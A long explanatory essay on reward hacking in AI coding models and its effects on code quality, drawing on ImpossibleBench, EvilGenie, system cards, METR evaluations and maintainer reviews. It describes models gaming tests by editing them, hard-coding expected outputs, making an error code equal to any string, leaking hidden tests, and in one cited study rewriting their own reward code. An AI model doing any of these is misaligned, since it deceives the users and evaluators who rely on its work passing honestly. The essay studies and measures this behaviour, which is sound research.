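Training can only reinforce what the model already sometimes writes, so the result depends on how often the starting model solves a task honestly compared with how often it special-cases the tests. The table uses invented rates.

| Task | Solves it honestly | Special-cases the tests | Special-cased share of rewarded programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 0.5% | 1% |
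| Hard | 1% | 4% | 80% |
| Impossible | 0% | 4% | 100% |

The model special-cases eight times as often on the hard task as on the easy one, but the special-cased share of rewarded programs is eighty times as high, because the model writes almost no honest solutions to the hard task. In the ideal case from the last section, training raises the pass rate without changing this share on either task, so special-cased programs would go from 4% to 80% of all attempts on the hard task. If the training set contains the two tasks in equal numbers, the special-cased share of all passing programs would rise from 8% to about 40%.

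GRPO also gives more weight to rare successes. If one program in a group of eight passes, its advantage is 2.47, compared with 0.94 for each passing program if four pass. On a hard task, the only passing program in a group is usually one that special-cases the tests, and GRPO then reinforces it more strongly than a genuine solution to an easier task.

A model can hard-code answers or add special cases only if it can find out or guess what the tests check. It may see the tests in the prompt, open them as files, or work them out from error messages. Hiding the tests makes special-casing much harder, but also removes information that helps with honest work.

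### Tests that contradict the task

Tasks with no honest solution give the clearest measurements. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took tasks from two established benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. In one version, they changed a single expected value, for example from 2 to 3. In the other, they kept the original check and added another that requires a different answer for the same input. A program that follows the instructions fails both versions, so any program that passes must have violated them.

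The benchmark includes 103 hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 repairs to real software projects from SWE-bench Verified. Agents could read and edit the tests and make up to ten submissions. The main prompt told them that if a test contradicted the task, they should stop and explain rather than write code to pass it.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered value, but only 2.9% of the contest problems with one altered value. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%, and o3 passed 49%.

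These figures cover all kinds of cheating, and models with similar totals cheated in different ways. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 classify the successful attempts. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, editing the tests accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 and o3 used each of four methods at least 14% of the time: editing tests, special-casing, storing extra information so that the same input gives different outputs, and redefining equality so that comparisons succeed. On the tasks with one altered value, OpenAI's models mostly special-cased, so much of GPT-5's 76% is special-casing. A similar total for a Claude model would mainly reflect edited tests.

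Some of the programs are elaborate. GPT-4.1, working on the documentation tool Sphinx, wrote code that checks whether the requested attribute is called `other_method`, the name used in the test, and if so supplies the string the test expects. Claude Sonnet 3.7 made a database client recognise the test's settings, count the calls and return a different database name on the second call. GPT-5 created an error code that counts as equal to any string. Code like this is worse than a plain wrong answer because it stays in the project and can mislead whoever works on it next.

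Prompt wording strongly affected cheating on the contest problems. When the prompt only asked for a function that met the specification and told the model not to modify the tests, GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of the contradictory problems. With the strict prompt, the rates fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. Wording mattered less on SWE-bench, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66%.

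The high rates under loose prompts partly reflect ambiguity about what the user wants. When a test conflicts with a description, a programmer may reasonably decide that the description is out of date. That justification is weaker when the prompt includes instructions for handling a flawed test, as it did for the 54% and 76% figures.

Repeated failure seems to encourage cheating. Allowing several submissions raised the models' average cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%. Letting agents end the task by asking for human help had a larger effect. It cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. A reward based only on correctness gives agents no such option, because an accurate report that the tests are wrong scores zero, the same as a failed program.

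Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero but also lowered scores on the original, solvable benchmark. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them but not from special-casing them.

Zhong and colleagues found that agents cheated more often on impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones, which seems to conflict with the argument about hard tasks. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) hid the solutions to text puzzles such as Wordle in a file and planted a bug in the game's code, then made the puzzles harder in five steps. But here cheating increased with difficulty across most of the five models and three games.

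The two results are compatible if cheating depends on how likely it is to succeed compared with an honest attempt. Harder puzzles made honest success less likely, while the hidden file stayed as easy to open. In ImpossibleBench, no task can be solved honestly, so the difficulty of the original task mainly affects how hard it is to cheat. Zhong and colleagues point out that even a shortcut may require an agent to understand the code it is changing. Both experiments show when finished models cheat, but neither trained a model, so they don't show what training reinforces.

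### Tests that a model can pass honestly

EvilGenie tests agents on problems that usually have an honest solution. Gabor and colleagues gave agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, each in a folder with the problem statement, a blank solution file, a test script and most of the test cases. They held back up to ten cases per problem without telling the agents. The agents had ten minutes and could edit any file. Several language models then judged the solutions, and people reviewed any that the judges or the automatic checks flagged.

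Nine of the problems are ambiguous because their tests either accept only one of several valid answers or contradict the problem statement. The table gives results for three commercial agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Behaviour | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded cases, 145 unambiguous problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
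| Heuristic solution, 145 unambiguous problems | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Hard-coded cases, 9 ambiguous problems | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% |

In total, the agents hard-coded answers in 4 of 435 attempts at unambiguous problems and in 9 of 27 attempts at ambiguous ones. Nine ambiguous problems are too few to estimate a precise rate or rank the agents, but the difference between the two groups is large. It also fits the selection argument, since a solution to an ambiguous problem may have little chance of passing without hard-coded answers.

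The rates on ambiguous problems are much higher than those in ImpossibleBench for similar contest problems. With a full set of tools, GPT-5 cheated on those about 0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 about 5%. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models are more willing to hard-code a valid alternative answer than a false one. A hard-coded answer to an ambiguous problem may be correct for that input, but it is still special-casing because the program can't answer new inputs in the same way.

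Two of Claude Code's three hard-coded programs for unambiguous problems failed even the tests it could see, so a strict pass-or-fail reward would have given them nothing in training. No hard-coded solution to an unambiguous problem passed every test. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions, however, passed both the visible and the held-back tests, and training would have reinforced them as if they were correct. Held-back tests are therefore a good defence against hard-coded answers but a weaker one against heuristics that usually work.

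Gabor and colleagues found that language models accurately spotted special-casing in these short programs. On ImpossibleBench, model judges caught 86–89% of cheating on the contest problems but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks. Estimates of cheating that rely on model judges therefore probably miss more cases in large software projects, where people most want to know how common cheating is.

### Rates in developers' system cards

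Developers publish some of their own measurements in system cards, the reports on safety and behaviour that accompany new models. Anthropic's February 2025 card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a section on the problem, titled "Excessive Focus on Passing Tests". The model usually tried several general solutions first. If they failed, it sometimes wrote code that just returned the expected values, and occasionally it edited the tests. Anthropic's user testing had missed the behaviour because it was rare in ordinary use. Adding a line to the system prompt that asked for robust, general solutions reduced it.

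The figures in these cards may be wrong. The May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 contained incorrect results for a set of impossible coding tasks. Anthropic (2025) published the right numbers elsewhere in August and corrected the card in September.

The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, reports a clear improvement over Sonnet 4. According to Gabor and colleagues, Anthropic used coding tasks prone to reward hacking and measured how often the models hacked them, using held-back tests and a classifier. The rate for Sonnet 4 was 5% by the held-back tests and 14% by the classifier. For Sonnet 4.5, it was 1% by both measures. Anthropic did not release the tasks and gave few details of the classifier.

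The improvement held on at least one test built by outsiders, EvilGenie, where Sonnet 4.5 did not reward-hack at all. When models used the same set of tools, Claude Sonnet 3.7 stood out for reward hacking on unambiguous problems, and the rate fell over time among Anthropic's reasoning models. Across all developers, Gabor and colleagues saw no significant trend. They also warn that the behaviour may have moved to harder tasks, because the problems stay the same while models get better at solving them.

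On EvilGenie, Sonnet 4's measured rate of reward hacking depends heavily on the definition. GPT-5, acting as the judge, marked 4.5% of Sonnet 4's runs as strict reward hacking. Including heuristic solutions raised the figure to 25.3%.

Models from 2026 still cheat often when no honest solution exists. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20.0% when the prompt discouraged cheating. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. Anthropic had reached a rate of 1% on a different set of tasks, so these higher rates don't show that cheating has increased. A low rate on solvable problems seems to be a poor predictor of the rate on impossible ones.

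It is harder to establish which changes in training lowered the rates, because successive models differ in data, size and rewards all at once. The changes that worked in ImpossibleBench were to the prompts and to what the models could access, not to the models themselves.

Experiments on small models offer some evidence about training itself. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in simple grid worlds where the visible reward differs from a hidden measure of good behaviour. Training raised the visible reward but did not improve the hidden measure, and sometimes lowered it. The models settled on strategies that already earned some reward before finding better ones. Dividing credit more finely among actions, prompting for exploration and encouraging more random behaviour did not solve the problem. The models' behaviour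 is what the selection argument predicts when a model finds a shortcut before the proper method, although moving around a grid is very different from writing software.

### Spread to other tasks

Special-casing learned on hard tasks could spread to easy ones through shared parameters, just as tangled code could. If this raised the rate of special-casing on the easy task in the earlier table from 0.5% to 5%, while honest solutions stayed at 50%, the special-cased share of passing programs would rise from 1% to 9%.

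A few examples of cheating may be enough to start reward hacking. *SpecBench* (2026), which studies reward hacking in long software projects, cites an experiment called Countdown-Code. In that experiment, 1% of the worked examples that a model imitated involved cheating, and severe reward hacking followed during reinforcement learning. The starting model's habits therefore matter even when they are rare.

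There is also evidence that learning one kind of cheating can lead models to others. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues in which language models trained in simple, easily exploited environments went on to cheat in more complex ones. Some altered the code that calculated their own reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey work of this kind in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* and propose that models learn a general strategy of satisfying the evaluator instead of doing the task. This is a hypothesis, and a narrower habit, such as looking at the tests when stuck, could explain much of the same behaviour in code.

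Cheating can also persist within a single session. Roth and colleagues had three models play series of ten Wordle games, with memory carried over from game to game. Once a model had opened the hidden solution file, it almost always did so again. The models weren't trained between games, so the cheating didn't spread through shared parameters. The model may have remembered where the file was.

The low rates in EvilGenie are evidence against a strong version of the argument that special-casing spreads. If it had spread freely, commercial agents would hard-code answers in far more than 1% of attempts at problems with fair tests. However, these agents have usually had other training, which may suppress special-casing.

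### METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol

By 2026 cheating had become common enough to undermine a leading measure of what models can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the evaluation includes more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

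In June 2026, METR (2026) reported three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, based on the same attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting cheating as failure, METR's standard method, may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding these attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the interval extends beyond five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three estimates robust and relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model's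 software skills were not far beyond those of its rivals.

METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model improved its score by exploiting a bug in the evaluation environment or using a strategy the task did not allow. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's definition covers more than special-casing, but in both examples the model obtained the kind of information that special-casing requires. Hiding the tests is therefore only a partial defence if the program under test can look for them.

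METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had evaluated with the same basic set of tools, but it did not publish the percentage. Gabor and colleagues report that in 2025 METR found reward hacking in 18 of 789 attempts by GPT-5, or 2.3%. METR notes that prompts and task wording can also affect the rate, which agrees with the results from ImpossibleBench. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

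In the system card for the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI similarly reports that the model went beyond what the user intended in agentic coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did, although the absolute rates were low. That category also includes unrequested actions that have nothing to do with tests.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

Weak tests reward mistakes even when the model doesn't try to exploit them. Gabor and colleagues recall an early example from GenProg, a system that repaired programs by random variation and selection. When its developers gave it a list to sort, it returned an empty one, because the test only checked that the output was in order. Selection alone produced this result, without any knowledge of the test or intention to cheat.

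In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues found that about 4,000 programming problems in a collection widely used for reinforcement learning had five tests or fewer. To produce better tests, they had a language model write code that generates inputs within each problem's stated limits, then ran a known correct solution to get the expected outputs. With the strongest model, this worked for 95% of problems, and the tests caught 93% of a set of wrong solutions. Language models had written those solutions to imitate programmers of different skill levels, so the 93% figure mainly concerns ordinary errors.

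Ye and colleagues then trained 7-billion-parameter models using GRPO without a KL penalty. Training with the new tests improved results on three standard benchmarks by 3–5%, about as much as carefully made manual tests did. They also found that poor tests can leave a model worse than it was before training, which would mean a loss of correctness, the one quality the reward is supposed to measure.

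Adding more tests helps against special-casing mainly if the model can't see them. A program that lists the answers to five visible tests can be extended to sixteen by adding lines. Such a list fails on hidden tests with new inputs, which is why none of the hard-coded solutions to EvilGenie's unambiguous problems passed all the hidden tests.

### Tests that reject right programs

Tests can also be too strict. One EvilGenie solution compares its result with known values to print each one with exactly the digits the tests expect. In two similar cases, the program calculated the correct answer and then hard-coded its format. These cluttered programs pass where cleaner ones might fail, so training on such tests could directly lower readability.

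In July 2026 OpenAI published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of SWE-bench Pro, which takes its tasks from the history of real software projects. Models' best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents then investigated these, with a researcher making the final judgement, and five experienced engineers separately reviewed each one. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%).

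Some tests required details of the implementation that the prompt never mentioned, so they rejected working programs. Some prompts left out requirements that the hidden tests enforced, while others pointed towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests checked too little and accepted incomplete fixes. The engineers named this last fault as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark.

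The pass rate shows that models can score on broken tasks. If 200 of the 731 tasks are broken, 531 are sound, yet a model with a pass rate of 80.3% has passed about 587, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the lower count, tests that check too little account for only about 30 of the broken tasks, so the model also met some requirements that the prompt had left out or misstated. It could have done this by following the project's conventions, guessing well or remembering the original change from public code. None of these is special-casing, but passing in these ways doesn't show that the model can do what the prompt asked.

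Training tasks built from the same kind of project history may have the same faults. The tests in a software project usually check one particular change, often after its contributors have discussed it at length, and were never meant to judge every possible solution. If a third of the tasks in a training set had such faults, many correct programs would score zero, and a model that could read the tests would score higher by copying their details than by following the instructions.

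## How maintainers and code analysers judge passing code

Even when the tests are fair and the model doesn't cheat, people may not want to keep a program that passes. In an open-source project, the maintainers, the developers who look after the code, make that decision. A contributor sends them a pull request, a proposed set of changes (a patch), and they either merge it or ask for more work. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from this process but uses tests instead of maintainers to judge each patch.

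### METR's merge study

In March, METR (2026) asked maintainers to review patches that models had written for the benchmark. It recruited four maintainers by cold email: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from existing benchmark runs by five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers reviewed 296 of them, 265 of which had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches for the same set of tasks, all of which the projects had merged.

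The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR did not tell them who or what had written each one. They may have guessed in some cases, because AI code often has a recognisable style and the human patches were already part of the projects. They couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any. The maintainers earned an hourly wage, plus a bonus if their peers rated the reviews as high quality. METR found no sign that they became harsher or more lenient when they reviewed another model's patch for the same task.

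The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had originally accepted all of them. Many of these rejections seem to have been over small problems, because the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. METR divides every merge rate by this 68% baseline, so a model gets an adjusted score of 50% if maintainers would merge 34% of its patches.

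On average, the models passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks. The maintainers would have merged the models' patches on about 21% of the tasks, or 31% after the adjustment. METR puts the gap between test scores and adjusted merge decisions at 24.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7. Among patches that passed the tests, the maintainers would have merged about 37% of the models' patches and 68% of those written by people.

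These figures count every patch that failed the tests as a rejection. To check whether this was fair, METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 tasks and found only one task on which the tests had rejected a valid patch.

The baseline is less certain because it comes from only 47 human patches. The true baseline rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which alone would put the gap anywhere from about 17 to 30 points. A gap remains across that whole range, but METR's standard error leaves out this uncertainty, so the 24.2-point estimate is less precise than it appears.

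METR doesn't claim that the models can't write mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after comments, and METR expects that better prompts could fix many of the problems.

### Bugs that the tests missed

The 24.2-point gap combines failures of correctness with failures of quality. Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection, which was that the patch did not solve the problem, that it broke other code, or that its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. The first two are failures of correctness that the tests missed, as the weak tests in the last section did. Only the third concerns the unmeasured task. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as saying that "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections were for basic functional errors.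 Attributing the whole gap to poor quality would therefore exaggerate the quality problem.

Recording only one main reason for rejection per patch also affects comparisons between models. A patch that is both buggy and badly written normally counts as a functional failure. If the next model fixes the bug but not the bad writing, the rejection moves into the code-quality category, which grows even though the code is no messier.

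The move from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 may be an example. The share of patches that maintainers would merge hardly rose, but on many tasks the patches went from failing the tests to passing them, with poor code quality as the maintainers' only complaint. The earlier move from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet brought a large rise in mergeable patches, but also more patches that passed the tests without solving the problem.

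METR describes the step from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 as mostly an improvement in code quality. The two models passed the tests on about the same number of tasks (60 and 63), so a large rise in passes can't explain the improvement. GPT-5 passed on 61 tasks, but its code quality was substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. Sonnet 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. For GPT-5, the figures are 39 minutes and 2 minutes. METR cautions that these estimates involve extrapolation because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. The gap between the test and maintainer figures is too large for extrapolation to explain, but the exact ratios may not be reliable.

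### Whether the gap is widening

METR also estimated how fast the gap changed from the oldest model to the newest. The table shows the size of the gap and its growth, with standard errors in brackets. Negative growth means the gap narrowed.

| Comparison | Gap, in points | Growth, in points a year |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Leading models only, adjusted | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
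| All five models, unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| scikit-learn only, adjusted | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only, adjusted | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only, adjusted | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap appears in every row, but its growth is much less certain. The main estimate of 9.6 points a year is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. It falls to 4.1 and is no longer significant at either level when METR keeps only models that were the best available at release. This removes only GPT-5, so the trend depends heavily on one model with unusually weak code quality. The growth estimates also differ across the three projects, and since Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, their results may partly reflect that reviewer's taste.

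Even if the gap were clearly widening, passing code would not necessarily be getting worse. Suppose that, after the adjustment, 55% of passing patches are good enough to merge, whichever model wrote them. The gap is then 45% of the pass rate, so it grows as models pass more tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on about 32% of tasks, and Sonnet 4.5, released 15 months later, on about 66%. With no change in the quality of passing patches, the gap would have grown from 14 points to 30, or by about 12 points a year. METR's estimate is slightly lower. Neglect would make the gap grow at about this pace, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest rise or fall in quality.

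Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. The blog post compares three descriptions of the merge rates by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its merge rate from the others. The squared error was 0.0129 for a steadily rising line, 0.0117 for a single step up at the end of 2024, and lowest, at 0.0100, for a constant. The post concludes that models had not become better at programming for over a year.

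If merge rates stayed flat from Claude 3.7 Sonnet onwards while the number of passing patches rose from 51 to 63, the accepted share of passing patches fell by about a fifth. That could be degradation, or the additional passes could have come from harder tasks. Five data points are too few to distinguish a flat line from a gently rising one, and with so little data this kind of test tends to favour the simplest description. One of the five points is GPT-5, which pulls down the end of the line.

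### An earlier review by METR

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a smaller study with longer tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running in a basic agent, attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects, 15 of them from the JavaScript library stdlib. The issues had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent could not see the tests, which makes special-casing very unlikely, and METR found none. METR excluded attempts in which the agent had found the human solution on GitHub.

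The agent passed the tests in 38% of its attempts, give or take 19 points. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its pull requests and found none ready to merge, but only four of them had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or type errors, and two had other quality problems, such as verbose or hard-to-read code. One of the four did not properly implement the core of the task.

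Most of these faults were about as common in the 11 pull requests that failed the tests as in the four that passed. For instance, eight of the 11 had formatting or type errors, compared with three of the four. METR therefore suspects that the faults have little to do with whether an agent passes, though four passing pull requests are too few to be sure.

METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make one of the passing pull requests mergeable, about a third of the time the whole task originally took. METR's staff made these estimates, not the projects' maintainers, and METR calls them very rough. The two projects also have unusually strict standards for documentation and testing, so the same code might have been good enough elsewhere. The 2026 study was more lenient, since its maintainers ignored missing tests, the only fault that all four passing patches shared.

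### Static analysis of newer models

The models in METR's study are now old. According to Kadam, the best system had reached 97% on SWE-bench Verified by September 2026, but nobody appears to have repeated the blind review by maintainers with models released after Sonnet 4.5. The closest follow-up uses static analysers instead of people.

*Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compared two pairs of models on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 repair tasks. Every model had the same agent software and the same prompt, which asked for a working fix and did not mention quality. The main comparison covers only the tasks that both the older and the newer model solved, so that harder tasks don't lower the newer model's average.

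| | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 and V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that both models solved | 71 | 56 |
| Same result from CodeQL | 66 | 52 |
| Same result from CodeScene | 61 | 45 |
| Lines changed, older model (median) | 6 | 4 |
| Lines changed, newer model (median) | 3 | 6.5 |

CodeQL counts breaches of rules about security, reliability and maintainability, while CodeScene scores how healthy a file's structure is. Neither measure differed significantly between the older and newer models, but so few pairs differed that the test had little chance of detecting a difference. Even if all five Claude pairs that differed under CodeQL had favoured the same model, the p-value would have been about 0.06. Given these results, a large change in either direction is unlikely for these tasks, but a small one remains possible. Opus 4.6's patches used slightly more processor time and about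 2% more memory than Sonnet 4's.

Sun and colleagues found a small but significant difference in CodeQL results when they compared everything each model had solved. The difference disappeared when they compared only the tasks both models had solved, but this comparison excludes the harder tasks that only the newer model could solve.

The study also ran both analysers on the human patches for these tasks, and the two gave different results. CodeQL reported more problems after the change than before it in 50.5% of the human patches, compared with 5% to 15% of each model's. CodeScene found a decline in 19.6% of the human patches, within the models' range of 16% to 26%. METR's maintainers clearly preferred human patches to AI ones, although they looked at different projects and tasks. A model could therefore do better than human developers on CodeQL's count and still write patches that maintainers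 dislike.

### Thirteen current models

Kadam compared code from 13 models that were current in October 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Kimi K3. Kadam measured capability as the share of programming-contest problems a model solved at the first attempt. The problems came from contests held after July 1, 2026, so no model could have seen them in training.

Models that solved more problems also wrote cleaner code. Across the 13 models, the solve rate had a correlation of −0.96 with the number of maintainability warnings per thousand lines and 0.90 with a model judge's quality score. More capable models also wrote more secure code, but not faster code. The solve rate's correlation was only 0.22 with one measure of efficiency and 0.15 with another.

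The result for speed applies only to short functions written to an ordinary task description. On GSO and SWE-fficiency, two benchmarks that ask an agent to make an existing project faster, scores correlated closely with the models' pass rates on DeepSWE, a benchmark of repository tasks (0.95 and 0.98). Stronger models can evidently write faster code, but by default they don't write it much more often than weaker models do. The correctness-only model in Jing and colleagues' experiment behaved similarly.

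Kadam calculated maintainability over all of a model's programs, including those that failed the tests. This alone can create a correlation between pass rate and maintainability. Suppose that every model's passing code had 15 warnings per thousand lines and its failing code had 30. A model that passes 25% of tasks would then average about 26 warnings, and one that passes 70% about 20, even though their passing programs were equally clean. The bias could also be in the opposite direction, because a failing program may be short and trivial and therefore have few warnings.

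A study by Sonar, which sells a static analyser, looked only at passing solutions. According to Kadam, it covered 4,442 Java assignments and found "no direct correlation" between a model's pass rate and the number of issues in its passing code. Kadam gives the study less weight because its methods offer weaker guarantees. The two results are compatible if stronger models mainly produce fewer failures and the quality of passing code changes little, which would be neglect. Because the two studies used different models, languages and tasks, the results also fit a real improvement in the newest models.

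Kadam's judge has better support than most. Three software engineers rated a sample of the same programs, and their ratings correlated fairly well with the judge's (0.67), although the engineers work at Kadam's company. A second judge, from another developer, mostly ranked the models in a similar order.

FrontierCode is the closest benchmark to a merge test for these models. It measures whether open-source maintainers would accept a pull request, including its style and respect for the project's conventions. Kadam reports a quality penalty of 1.25 to 7.59 points for frontier models on it. This penalty isn't comparable with METR's 24.2-point gap, because METR's gap includes bugs that the tests missed and its human reviewers also rejected almost a third of the human-written patches. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all publish their FrontierCode scores, which is evidence that model developers now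 pay attention to more than tests.

### Code in real projects

A review before merging can't show how the code fares afterwards. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a study of pull requests by five coding agents and by people in the same repositories, makes the same criticism of benchmarks in general, which measure success in controlled runs and don't follow accepted code in an active project.

One study examines ongoing GitHub projects whose developers adopted the Cursor editor. It uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in these projects with the change over the same period in similar projects that did not adopt Cursor. If warnings rise from 100 to 160 in the adopting projects and from 100 to 120 in the others, the method attributes 40 of the 60 added warnings to the editor. This removes trends that affect all projects, but it assumes that the two groups would otherwise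 have changed in the same way. That assumption may fail if, for example, teams adopt Cursor just as they start a period of rushed development.

As Kadam summarises the study, adoption brought a large but temporary increase in development speed and a substantial, lasting increase in static-analysis warnings and code complexity. Warnings stay in the code until somebody removes them, so those added during a few months of faster work can remain after the gain in speed has ended. Part of the increase in warnings and complexity may also come from there being more code, rather than worse code per line.

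In another study, Liu and colleagues (not the group that found GRPO's length bias) traced static-analysis issues to AI-authored commits (saved sets of changes) in thousands of GitHub repositories. Most of the issues were code smells, patterns such as overlong functions that suggest poor design but aren't bugs. A substantial share of the issues remained in the latest version of the code, so people don't always fix what the model introduces, perhaps because nobody noticed the issues or because they were harmless. The study doesn't show that AI commits leave more unfixed issues than human ones.

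Kadam also mentions an analysis by the company GitClear, which found a rising share of copied and pasted lines and a falling share of lines that developers moved while reorganising code. The finding agrees with the Cursor study, but an industry-wide trend can have many causes, and Kadam treats the analysis as weaker evidence.

### The complaint about newer models

In 2025 some programmers complained that newer models wrote less clean code than the original GPT-4 of 2023. They said GPT-4's functions were short and clear but often broken, while later models wrote long functions that worked but were full of redundant checks. They argued that when a program has to run correctly the first time, training penalises a bug heavily and an unnecessary check hardly at all. In the terms of the 1991 incentive model, they were saying that tidiness and reliability are substitutes.

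The complaint is anecdotal. It relies on reconstructed examples instead of a sample of programs from both models, and it compares code that often fails with code that usually works. Comparing only passing programs might give quite different results, because it would exclude the functions that are clear but broken.

One function in METR's 2025 review does fit the description. The task was to cut a piece out of a text without splitting emoji and other combined characters. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent's version begins with three checks of its arguments' types that the human version lacks. Later, the agent's code sets a count to the number of breaks in the text plus one, then tests whether the count is zero, which can't happen. This last check is harmless, but a reader has to work out why it is there.

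The larger data sets can't show whether code got worse between 2023 and early 2025, because none of them includes the original GPT-4. METR's oldest model dates from 2024. But the earlier code had flaws too. In a study of ChatGPT that Kadam cites, static analysers found style or maintainability issues in 1,930 of 4,066 solutions (47%).

There is clearer evidence that the decline did not continue. METR saw code quality improve from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5. Sun and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 changed half as many lines as Sonnet 4 on the same tasks without producing more warnings, whereas padding fixes with redundant checks would add lines. But DeepSeek's newer model wrote longer patches than its predecessor, and GPT-5 had weaker code quality than Claude models with similar test results. The direction of change seems to depend on the developer, so a general rule that newer models write messier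 code is hard to defend.

### Why these results do not isolate the reward

All these studies examined finished models, which have learned from tests but also from human code, human preferences and sometimes rewards for style. The five models in METR's study come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which publish little about the rewards they use for code.

A change in quality between two releases is the sum of all these influences. Suppose that 30 of every 100 passing patches by a starting model are messy. Training on tests raises this to 40, and a later stage based on human preferences lowers it to 25. An outsider who sees only the starting and final models would conclude that training had improved the code, and would miss the harm from training on tests. Suppose instead that training on tests leaves the figure at 30, but the preference stage raises it to 35 because people like answers that look thorough.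 The outsider might wrongly attribute the increase to training on tests.

GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out within two months of each other and passed the tests on almost the same number of tasks, yet the maintainers found GPT-5's code quality much worse. Skill at passing tests evidently doesn't determine quality. The difference might come from Anthropic rewarding style, from the human code each model learned from, or from the way each model works with the agent software, but there isn't enough public information to tell these explanations apart.

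Kadam's correlation has the same problem on a larger scale, because the developers of the strongest models can also afford more data, larger networks and more work on quality. The strongest models don't write the messiest code, though we might expect them to if training on tests badly damaged maintainability and they had received the most of that training. This is evidence against severe damage that the rest of training doesn't repair, but a moderate effect could still be hidden by everything else the developers do.

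The difference between human and AI patches doesn't isolate the effect of the reward either, because the models may have been just as far behind people before they were trained on it. In 2025 METR suggested that training on automatically checked rewards would make models better at work that tests can check than at work that tests can't check. But a model trained only to imitate human code could show the same pattern, because it might learn a project's conventions more slowly than it learns to fix bugs.

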